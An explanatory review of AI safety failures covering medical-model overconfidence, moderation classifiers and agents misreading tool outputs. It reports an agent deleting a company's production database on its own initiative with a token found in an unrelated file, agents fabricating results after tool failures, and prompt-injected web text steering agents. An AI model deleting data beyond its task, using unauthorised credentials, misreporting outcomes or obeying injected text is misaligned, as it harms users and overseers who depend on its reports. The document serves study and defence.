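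Larger commercial models have had related problems. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models from 2025 kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on image benchmarks when given no images. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images they had not supplied, it invented diseases more often than it reported normal results, so the errors did not always lean towards "normal".

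### Confident errors on radiology questions

A model can choose a dangerous answer and stick to it even when the question has no image. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 open models 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had labelled every option beforehand, marking it high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement, and unsafe if it directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation.

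They count an answer as dangerously overconfident if it is wrong, its option is high-risk or unsafe, and the model's confidence is at least 0.80. Confidence here means how stable the answer is when the model answers the same question repeatedly, usually 20 times:

$$C = 1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log(n+1)}$$

In this formula, $p_a$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $a$, and $n$ is the number of options. The extra 1 allows for attempts that gave no valid answer. On a four-option question, 19 matching answers out of 20 give a confidence of 0.88, but an 18–2 split gives just under 0.80, which is below the cut-off. A model therefore counts as dangerously overconfident only if it picks the same harmful option almost every time.

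Each model answered under six conditions. In three of them, it had no extra material, a short explanation by a radiologist who knew the answer ("clean evidence"), or that explanation with a distracting sentence added. In the other three, it had passages from the reference site Radiopaedia (standard retrieval), a report that a multi-step search program had compiled from the site (agentic retrieval), or as much retrieved text as would fit.

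| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra material | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Clean evidence plus a distraction | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Maximum text | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The two kinds of retrieval gave the clearest example of accuracy improving while safety worsened. Agentic retrieval was 2.1 percentage points more accurate than standard retrieval, but dangerous overconfidence rose from 5.7% to 8.0%, the same as with no extra material. The models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were both harmful and stable. This may be because a finished report pushes a model towards the same answer each time, whether or not the report is right. Average confidence in high-risk errors was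 93.0% with agentic retrieval and 87.8% with no extra material.

Filling the models' context with text barely changed their accuracy, but dangerous overconfidence fell by two points, at least partly because their answers became less stable in general. Clean evidence produced the largest change in the table, making the models much more accurate and much safer. However, no clinic could routinely supply such evidence, because whoever wrote it already knew the answer.

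A dangerously overconfident answer may name the wrong disease rather than read disease as normal. The rates also depend on one radiologist's judgement of what counts as risky, and a second radiologist agreed on the high-risk label for only about 60% of the options. The confidence result matters more here, because a clinic that asked a doctor to check only the unstable answers would miss these errors.

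### A second model to catch dangerous errors

In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) tried to correct dangerous labels automatically. Their first model sorts skin lesions into seven types, three malignant and four benign. A second model uses the first model's probabilities to predict whether its label is wrong. If the second model predicts an error, a third predicts whether the error confuses a benign lesion with a malignant one, or the reverse. If the third model predicts that it does, the system changes the label from a benign type to the most probable malignant type, or from a malignant type to the most probable benign one.

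On 1,512 skin images, this reduced errors across that line from 220 to 145 (34.1%). Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates's breakdown shows that all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, and that the number of cancers labelled benign rose slightly. They nevertheless present the result as a gain in safety. The results were better on images of prostate tissue, where the system missed fewer cancers.

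| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Skin: cancers labelled benign | 67 | 70 |
| Skin: benign lesions labelled malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Prostate: cancers labelled benign | 136 | 115 |
| Prostate: benign tissue labelled malignant | 55 | 52 |

The drawback was that the error detector also flagged correct labels as mistakes by the first model. These made up about a third of the flagged skin labels and about half of the flagged prostate labels. Many of these false alarms did no harm, because the system changed a label only when the further classifier also predicted a dangerous mistake.

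For skin lesions, simply training a network to separate benign from malignant gave an overall accuracy of 89.4%, compared with 90.4% for the corrected system and 85.5% for the original. The detector used in the correction receives only the first model's probabilities, not the image, so it cannot distinguish a melanoma from an ordinary mole if the first model gives both the same probabilities.

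## Harmful content passed as safe by moderation systems

Whether a message counts as harmful depends on a written policy, which moderation software only approximates. The software can pass a harmful message because of a gap in its categories, training examples or scores. Messages have no equivalent of the biopsy that can show a "benign" label was wrong, and often nobody notices the error unless a reader complains.

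### From policy to decision

Suppose a town runs an online forum whose rules ban threats, hate speech, scams and sexual content. The staff turn the rules into four categories and define each one. People, or a larger AI model, then label thousands of example messages by category. A classifier trained on these examples estimates the probability that each new message belongs to each category. The software blocks the message if any of these probabilities reaches a set threshold, such as 50%.

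"Safe" is often not a category at all. Many moderation classifiers compute a separate probability for each category from that category's score alone:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

Some moderation systems score each category of harm separately, so the scores, unlike softmax probabilities, don't have to add up to 100%. If a forum blocks a message only when at least one category reaches 50%, it will publish a message that scores 45% for threats and 45% for hate speech. The label "safe" then means only that no category reached its threshold.

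Some harmful messages fit no category. A post assuring new parents that a recalled cot is fine to use is dangerous, but it is not a threat, hate speech, a scam or sexual content. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran four guard models and a range of general-purpose language models on the same English messages from public safety tests. One of the guards, ShieldGemma 9B, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful messages, including most of those from BeaverTails, a test set with 14 categories of harm. ShieldGemma was arguably applying its narrower policy correctly, but it would still let many harmful messages through if someone installed it as a general filter.

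Other messages are harmful only in context. "See you outside your office at five" is ordinary between friends, but threatening if the recipient has asked the sender to stop contacting them. A filter that scores one message at a time has to give both the same label. Giving the filter the whole conversation helps only if the filter uses the relevant part. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, placed the decisive phrase at different points in increasingly long harmless texts, and several guard models did much worse when the phrase came early.

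Classifiers may also miss threats in dialects they have seen little of. For example, a regional dialect's usual phrase for "pay a visit" might also mean "beat up", and a classifier with little exposure to the dialect would probably learn only the polite meaning. Hu's tests cannot show how often this happens, since they are all in English and do not separate results by dialect.

The people who label training examples may disagree. If two of three annotators read "someone should teach that referee a lesson" as grumbling, the message may be labeled safe with no record of the third annotator's disagreement. Hu had two leading language models relabel 150 test items. On the 25 from a dataset called Aegis, the models agreed closely with each other (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well with the dataset's own labels (0.68 and 0.61). The models may share biases,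 so this doesn't prove the labels wrong. For another dataset, which rates statements from 1 to 5 for toxicity, Hu left out everything rated 3, which makes the labels cleaner but removes the statements people found hardest to judge.

### A category that failed in every model

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, August 2026) described safety classifiers small enough to run without a graphics processor. The researchers trained them to reproduce the labels of an existing guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, which had assigned each of about 97,000 prompts to one of seven categories of harm or to none. They then tested Llama Guard and the smaller models on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts that Llama Guard had not labelled.

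| | Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | DistilBERT (student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 0.5 billion | 66 million |
| Harmful prompts passed as safe | 26.4% | 29.2% | 22.9% |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 4.8% | 3.8% | 10.3% |

Many of the test prompts were designed to be difficult, so a filter's miss rates on ordinary traffic would probably be different. When the models misclassified a harmful prompt, they usually assigned it no category of harm rather than the wrong one. A filter would still block a fraud prompt labelled "hate speech", but it would let an unlabelled one through. The models most often failed to flag hate speech and defamation, followed by nonviolent crime.

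The training data partly explains the tendency to classify prompts as safe. About 68% of the examples were safe, and some kinds of harm were rare, so da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave the rare categories extra weight during training. When they removed that weighting from one small network, the share of harmful prompts it blocked fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. Its false alarm rate also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%.

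Every model did badly on one category, harmful advice. Across the full test, the models gave that label to only about 14% of the prompts that should have had it. The models ranged from a network with 4 million parameters to the teacher with 8 billion, and their designs were quite different. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the problem was the category, since greater capacity did not help.

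Their category was broader than the one in AILuminate, the public standard on which they based their list. AILuminate's category covers bad specialist advice, such as medical, legal or financial advice, and they added other harmful advice. According to their analysis, the models usually labelled such prompts either as safe, because advice reads as harmless out of context, or as nonviolent crime, because they detected the act that the advice was about. The researchers propose returning to AILuminate's definition and classifying advice about committing an act under the act itself.

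This is plausible, but the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. All the students learned from the same teacher, so they would all inherit its blind spots. Only one code in the teacher's own hazard list, the one for specialist advice, counted as harmful advice in the new list. The teacher had no code for the added cases, so the students can have seen very few of them correctly labelled. They may have failed at the broader category because their training data hardly contained it.

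The test labels are another possible cause. The researchers converted each test set's original categories into their own seven but did not check the result against human judgement. They point out that a conversion mistake would affect all models alike and so leave their ranking unchanged. That is true, but such a mistake would also produce a failure shared by all models.

The results on the standard's own prompts, where harmful advice should follow the narrower definition, give the argument some support. The models' F1 scores for harmful advice ranged from 0.29 to 0.42 on these prompts, compared with about 0.20 on the full test. The scores on the standard's prompts were close to the same models' scores for nonviolent crime, but the improvement could also be due to the different prompts. The three larger language models scored about 0.41 or 0.42 and two smaller classifiers about 0.30, although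 the gap is uncertain because there were only 76 harmful-advice prompts.

The broad definition probably contributed to the failure, but the study can't separate its effect from those of the teacher and the converted labels. To isolate it, researchers could have people relabel the training and test prompts under both definitions, then retrain the models on each version. The practical damage is smaller than the 14% suggests, because a prompt labelled as nonviolent crime instead of harmful advice still does not reach the chatbot.

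### Confidence in guard models

Human review of doubtful messages relies on the guard's confidence. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, made the first broad measurement of whether guard models' confidence deserves that trust, covering nine models and twelve public benchmarks. Their main measure was expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps according to how many predictions each bin holds:

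$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a guard labels half its inputs with 95% confidence and is right on 80% of them, and labels the other half with 70% confidence and is right on 70%. Its ECE is half of 15 points plus half of zero, or 7.5%.

WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on chatbots' replies, at 11.4%. The worst averages were around 28% for both tasks. Several models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence on the prompts that Liu and colleagues examined in detail. WildGuard classified prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but was poorly calibrated on them,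 with an ECE of 34.9%.

Some of the moderation models' confidence had little to do with the text they were classifying. When Liu and colleagues gave WildGuard a prompt consisting of a single space, it returned a 99.5% probability of "safe". The label is reasonable, but the probability is suspiciously high for an input with no content. In another test, they replaced chatbots' replies with a space and asked Llama Guard 3 to label the reply. The average probability of "safe" was 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones, so the model was partly labelling the prompt instead of the reply. This led to false alarms in the test, but the same reliance on the prompt could help a harmful reply to a harmless prompt pass as safe.

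Liu and colleagues reduced some of the errors with temperature scaling and contextual calibration, two ways of adjusting the probabilities after training, but neither worked for every model and dataset.

Newer guards have not clearly solved the problem of poor calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes extra training meant to make guards give reworded messages the same label. This training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard models by 35–40%, but two versions of Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of 23–29% on BeaverTails. In 2026, Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on seven test sets. Llama Guard 4 had an average ECE of 12.7%, worse than Llama Guard 3 at 9.5%, and the largest Qwen3Guard model averaged 13.8%. Llama Guard 4 also did far worse than Llama Guard 3 on a measure that penalises confident mistakes especially heavily (1.69 compared with 0.47, where lower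 is better).

Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 8.8%. Most guards read a message and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how likely the message's words would be if the message were safe and if it were unsafe, then picks the label under which the words are more likely. Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the model account for the whole message, whereas an ordinary guard can react to one suspicious phrase. The improvement over Llama Guard 3 is modest, though, and LLaDA-Guard's ECE on BeaverTails was still 14.2%.

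These averages depend heavily on the test data. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 9.5% in Lek and colleagues' tests and 15.5% in Hu's. In Liu and colleagues' tests, its ECE was 16.1% for prompts and 24.0% for replies. Comparing the best figure from 2024 with the best from 2026 is therefore a poor way to measure progress. Hu's results are still useful because they show calibration alongside the two kinds of error.

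| Guard model | Harmful messages missed | False alarms | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% | 15.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% | 17.8% |

WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the test sets. Even so, the two guard models with the fewest false alarms missed harmful content most often and were the worst calibrated.

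A low ECE can also hide confident misses. OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose model in the same study, had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking, 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful messages. Its ECE was 6.3% on harmless messages and 31.0% on harmful ones. Some of its "safe" labels also depended more on the question's format than on the message. Hu asked the model to answer A to flag a message and B to let it pass. On one test set of moral judgements, swapping the two letters cut its miss rate from 80% to 2% and raised its false alarm rate from 3% to 73%.

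Letting a guard model reason in words before it answers may make its confidence scores less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only guard was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 4.3%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold changes almost nothing and a reviewer can't use the scores to pick out doubtful cases. With the false alarm rate held at 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

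Stronger general-purpose models can also be confident when they are wrong. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol judged whether text contained invented information, a task close to moderation. Its confidence was at least 0.9 in 69% of its errors, compared with 88% of all its decisions, so errors were somewhat rarer among its confident decisions than overall.

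### Meta's decision to remove less

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided that its systems were removing too many harmless posts. It limited its automatic filters mainly to illegal content and serious violations, and began to rely more on user reports for lesser violations. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying the filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content".

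Some harmful posts stay up under these rules without being misclassified as harmless. A filter may give a post an 85% probability of breaking the rules but leave it up because the threshold is now 95%, or it may no longer check for that kind of violation. Meta's published figures don't separate these misses from posts that the software wrongly scored as harmless.

Meta had good reason to worry about false alarms. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in ten removals may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the US, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

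However, a platform that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals even if its software is no more accurate, as Social Media Today pointed out about the first figures. Meta did act on less content in a range of policy areas that quarter. A better measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one removal in ten was still wrong, which is at the low end of the estimate from before the change. The precision figures are global and the 75% figure covers only the US, so they don't contradict each other, but much of the US improvement may have come from removing less.

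Precision also does not measure how many harmful posts stay up. Meta covers those by publishing prevalence, its estimate of the share of content views that go to posts breaking a given rule. After January 2025, prevalence stayed about level in most areas but rose for violent and graphic content on Facebook. The table adds figures for late 2025 from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's main explanation for the change |
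|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in a year and a half, but the new policy can't be blamed for all of the increase. The clearest evidence that the policy contributed comes from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta attributed the rise to its changes to reduce mistakes and took steps to limit the damage. The later fall, after Meta adjusted its detection software, also suggests that enforcement affects how much violent content people see.

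Prevalence is an imperfect measure because Meta estimates it by labelling samples of content. Better labelling can raise the figure even if users see the same posts as before, as Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) acknowledges about an earlier rise. Looser rules can lower it, because posts that are newly allowed no longer count as violations even though users still see them. The digital rights organisation SMEX argues that the January changes altered how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech, so stable figures probably do not reflect what is happening on its platforms.

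People who care about the same users can disagree about how much harmful content to risk missing in order to avoid wrongful removals. EFF, a US digital rights group, condemned Meta's changes to its hate speech rules but said that relying less on automatic flagging was, in theory, a positive step that should reduce censorship. Meta estimated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025, but with hundreds of billions of posts, that could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes.

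Whether misses or false alarms matter more depends on how common harmful content is and how much damage each miss does. In Hu's comparison, if 5% of messages are harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo-2-7B is the best choice even though it misses 54% of harmful messages, because it raises so few false alarms about the harmless 95%. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, other models do better. That ratio may be reasonable for threats and far too high for mild insults, so Meta's decision to treat serious and minor violations differently makes sense, even if one disagrees with how it separated them.

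Better software can miss less harmful content and also wrongly flag less harmless content. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes newer systems that caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026. Meta made these comparisons itself, and they cover types of content where it chose to report success.

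Meta has also used language models to remove posts from the queue for human review when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rules. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but if a model mistakenly labels a harmful post safe with high confidence, the post leaves the queue before a reviewer sees it.

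## Dangerous tool outputs that agents treat as routine

An agent can delete files, send emails or move money, whereas a moderation filter only determines what happens to a message. The agent chooses each action based on text that other programs return. If it mistakes a dangerous result for a routine one, its next action may cause harm before anyone can check how it classified the result.

### The agent loop

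An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes anything. The model then writes the next call, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. In symbols:

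$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t + a_t + o_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action that the model $\pi$ generates from it, and $o_t$ is the tool's output. The plus signs mean that the harness adds each new piece of text to the end of the context. The real state of the database or bank account does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the next action only through the information about it in the context.

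Tool outputs usually contain little information about danger. Suppose a user asks an agent to empty the test database, and a tool returns "orders_db, 48 tables, status: ok". The tool could return the same line for a test copy and for the database customers are using. The model has to infer which one it is, and its later steps will depend on that inference.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's honesty depends on whether the tool output flags a problem. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools that never returned a usable value, and counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value anyway or blamed a made-up restriction. No replies were dishonest when the output carried an error status, but 45.3% were when the status was "ok" and the value read "[REDACTED]". That figure includes replies that merely repeated the unusable text as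 the answer, which is less harmful than inventing a bank balance.

Across all eight kinds of failure, the rate was 14.1%. It fell to 0.9% when the prompt required Gemini 2.5 Flash to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. The model could evidently recognise most of the failures, but often did not check for them until the prompt required a label. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, but Sethi and colleagues found the same problem in three others.

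### Four confusions

Agents have to infer which system they are working on, whether the last step worked, whether they can undo the next one, and whose instructions they are reading, and they can get any of these wrong.

Developers usually test changes in a staging environment, which is a copy of the live system, called production. The two often have similar names and accept the same commands. An agent asked to reset the staging site might take a database address from a settings file without noticing that it points to production. Agents have also mistaken live systems for simulated ones during security tests.

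For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code. When the instructions named the target exactly, 9.6% of the runs in which an agent acted affected something the user had not meant. When they described the target most vaguely, the share rose to 75.1%. The agents generally picked a plausible target instead of asking which one the user meant.

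Agents acted about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instructions described a contained, low-impact system, and in 64.0% when the instructions described a shared or production system where a mistake would be permanent. Since the instructions described the higher stakes, some of these agents may have ignored the hazard rather than misclassified it. The study used smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and switched off the confirmation prompts that many users rely on. Ji and colleagues recommend training agents to ask when the target is unclear.

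An agent can also mistake a failed or partial operation for a successful one. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately introduced faults into the tools of four agents. In one test, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

| Fault | Correct result | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
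|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data returned as a success | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Agents gave far more false answers when a tool returned partial data than when it refused outright, though they also reached the correct result more often. The 38.3% figure probably understates the problem, because in some of the partial-data runs the fault left the data unchanged. Agents seldom checked partial or corrupted data, and in 91% of the runs where a tool returned it, they repeated the call at most once.

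Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model supervise the agent and used code to compare the agent's answers with the tool outputs. Together, these changes reduced wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% across all faults. But the code can only check an answer against the data the tools returned. A correct sum of half the rows would match that data, so this kind of check should accept the $32,000 total.

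Whether an action can be undone is just as hard to tell from a tool's output. An agent that needs disk space might delete a folder expecting it to go to a recycle bin, when the command erases it immediately. Some tools have labels that describe their effects, but the labels may be unreliable. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) drafted their own reversibility ratings, which differed from the tools' labels for 118 of 481 tools. The draft ratings are uncertain too, since only 75 of the 148 ratings approved by a reviewer working with AI matched them.

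An agent may also notice a problem only after it has acted. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes tests in which more than one record could match a request for an irreversible cancellation. In one set of runs where Qwen3.5-27B went ahead, its final message mentioned the other matching record 63% of the time, after the cancellation had gone through. Three other models often asked questions about clear requests, yet they still acted at their usual rate when a tool had cut its output short.

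The last confusion is about who wrote the text. An agent that summarises a web page has to read everything on it, including any sentence that tells AI assistants to send the user's files elsewhere. The user's request and the stranger's sentence are both text in the same context, and if the model treats the stranger's sentence as part of the task, it may carry it out. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 600 adversarial tasks and found that they went along with the attack in 9.0% to 44.2% of tasks, depending on the model. Those rates combine several types of attack and count a model's agreement in words even when no harm followed.

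### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. The agent then destroyed the company's production data, according to founder Jer Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

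The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, or block of storage, at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. To get access, it searched for a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes.

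The agent then sent a single command that identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, which erased the production database and the volume's backups. The next morning, car rental companies had no record of bookings for the customers at their counters. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old.

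Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact with Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Making contact had taken more than a day, partly because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the case, as Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

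The agent apparently assumed, without checking, that deleting the volume would affect only staging. Even if that had been true, the agent would have been wrong to delete storage on its own initiative with a borrowed token, but the damage would have been much smaller.

Permissions and backups determined how much damage the assumption caused. A token limited to staging could not have deleted production data. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but the same deletion took effect immediately when a program requested it. Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed but the company had not made the choice obvious. Crane believed every token had full powers. Railway also kept separate off-site backups for disasters, but after the deletion its interface made the backups look unavailable.

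Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs and to the backups themselves. Had that delay applied earlier, PocketOS could have reversed the agent's mistake almost at once. Crane also wanted a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. This would help if the person confirming reads the request carefully, but users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, according to an Anthropic figure that Ji and colleagues cite.

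A similar accident had already happened to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the education site DataTalks.Club. Chandler reports that Grigorev's Claude Code agent deleted the site's production database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. Afterwards Grigorev left the agent as it was but added more backups, daily restore tests, and protection against deletion.

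### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far. By the time Crane asked, the agent could draw on its instructions, the command and information about its effects, so it could have written the same apology whatever had led to the deletion.

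Another reason for doubt is that, in several studies cited by Sethi and colleagues, models gave plausible explanations that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which in this case meant accepting blame.

Parts of the confession can be checked. A full log would show whether the agent had read Railway's documentation, and Crane confirmed that the rules the agent quoted were consistent with its instructions. But the rule it quoted at most length prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so it is debatable whether the agent broke that rule.

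The claim about staging is harder to check, because Crane published the command but not any reasoning the agent wrote before it. The agent may have mistaken the volume for a staging copy, which would make this a misclassified hazard. Or it may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to. Reasoning written before the deletion would be better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. An even better test would be to rerun the task many times, with the volume clearly marked as production in half the runs, and see whether the agent deletes it less often in those runs.

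### Finding the risky step in a record

If an agent misreads its own situation, another model might catch the mistake by reading a record of the agent's work. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 536 artificial records, called trajectories, averaging about 24 steps. In all of them, nobody attacks the agent, the users' requests are harmless, and the tools work as designed, although they sometimes return errors. In 400 trajectories, the agent does something that could have serious consequences, such as sending a payment without checking the recipient. The other 136 are safe.

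Models first judged whether a trajectory was safe or unsafe, and were told to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt. They then identified each risky step and assigned it to one of five broad types. In the third and most detailed task, they chose from 12 narrower types.

People classified 93.1% of trajectories correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.65% in the most detailed task, but only 78.9% when asked to answer just "safe" or "unsafe". Always answering "unsafe" would score 74.6%, so these accuracies look better than they are. In the safe-or-unsafe task, Opus missed about 24% of the unsafe trajectories, while people missed 5.5%.

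The human score may also be too high. Wang and colleagues kept only trajectories that all three annotators had accepted, which removed many of the debatable ones, and they trained the human test-takers together with the annotators. Still, the gap was much wider for individual steps, with people finding 89% of the risky ones and Opus finding 56% in the most detailed task.

Wang and colleagues analysed the mistakes two other models made on the five broad types. They counted a risky step as missed if the model flagged nothing within three steps of it.

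| Type of violation | Example | Missed by GPT-5.5 | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Books a hotel when the user only wanted a comparison | 28.0% | 24.8% |
| Capability | Tries to edit a document with read-only access | 46.3% | 37.6% |
| Factual | Reports a price of $90 when the tool returned $120 | 62.2% | 63.7% |
| Procedural | Transfers money without confirming the account | 48.3% | 48.8% |
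| State | Reports an email as sent after the tool returned an error | 42.7% | 31.4% |

A hotel booking that nobody requested stands out as soon as the model compares it with the request. A wrong price is harder to catch because the model has to compare a fluent sentence with a number that may be many steps back. Procedural violations are also hard to catch because the model has to notice that a step is missing.

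The models did much worse when they saw only the beginning of a trajectory. Wang and colleagues cut off each unsafe trajectory just after its first risky action, before later steps revealed the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 87.5% of the complete unsafe trajectories but only 40% of the shortened ones, and GPT-5.5 fell from 85.5% to 45%. Both still labelled about nine in ten safe beginnings correctly, so they were much more likely to mistake an unsafe beginning for a safe one than the reverse. A system meant to stop an agent in time would have to judge the action before seeing its result.

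Guard models designed to screen messages were almost useless here with their standard prompts. ShieldGemma, for example, flagged only one of the 400 unsafe trajectories.

### Judging an action and taking one

HINTBench tests models as reviewers, so it doesn't measure how often they make these mistakes when doing the work themselves. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) compares the two roles in newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare.

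In 86 of the cases, the model only has to say whether a proposed action should go ahead, be blocked or wait. In the others, it has to investigate with tools and then either act or decide not to. For example, before refunding a charge, it has to confirm that this charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. Looking up a different charge for the same amount does not count. The ranges below cover two harnesses for each model.

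| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Judged a proposed action correctly | 96.5–97.7% | 94.2–96.5% |
| Completed a single-action task correctly | 54.2–60.3% | 47.3–52.7% |
| Acted before gathering the required evidence, when it acted | 38.8–43.2% | 45.8–50.4% |
| Succeeded when it acted after gathering the evidence | 100% | 95.4–97.2% |

Once the models had gathered the evidence for an action, they rarely failed to carry it out. Their main weakness was acting too soon, as if a condition they hadn't checked were already met. SafeActBench fails an agent for acting without evidence even when the result is correct, so many of these actions may have been right, and the failure rates don't measure harm. But an agent that refunds charges without checking them will eventually refund the wrong one.

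Judging and acting were tested on different cases, which could explain part of the gap. Lin and colleagues then tested three of their model-harness combinations on both, using the same cases. All three judged at least 95% of the proposed actions correctly, but none completed more than 52% of the tasks. Tang and colleagues had found a similar gap in much older models, so it has persisted as models improved.

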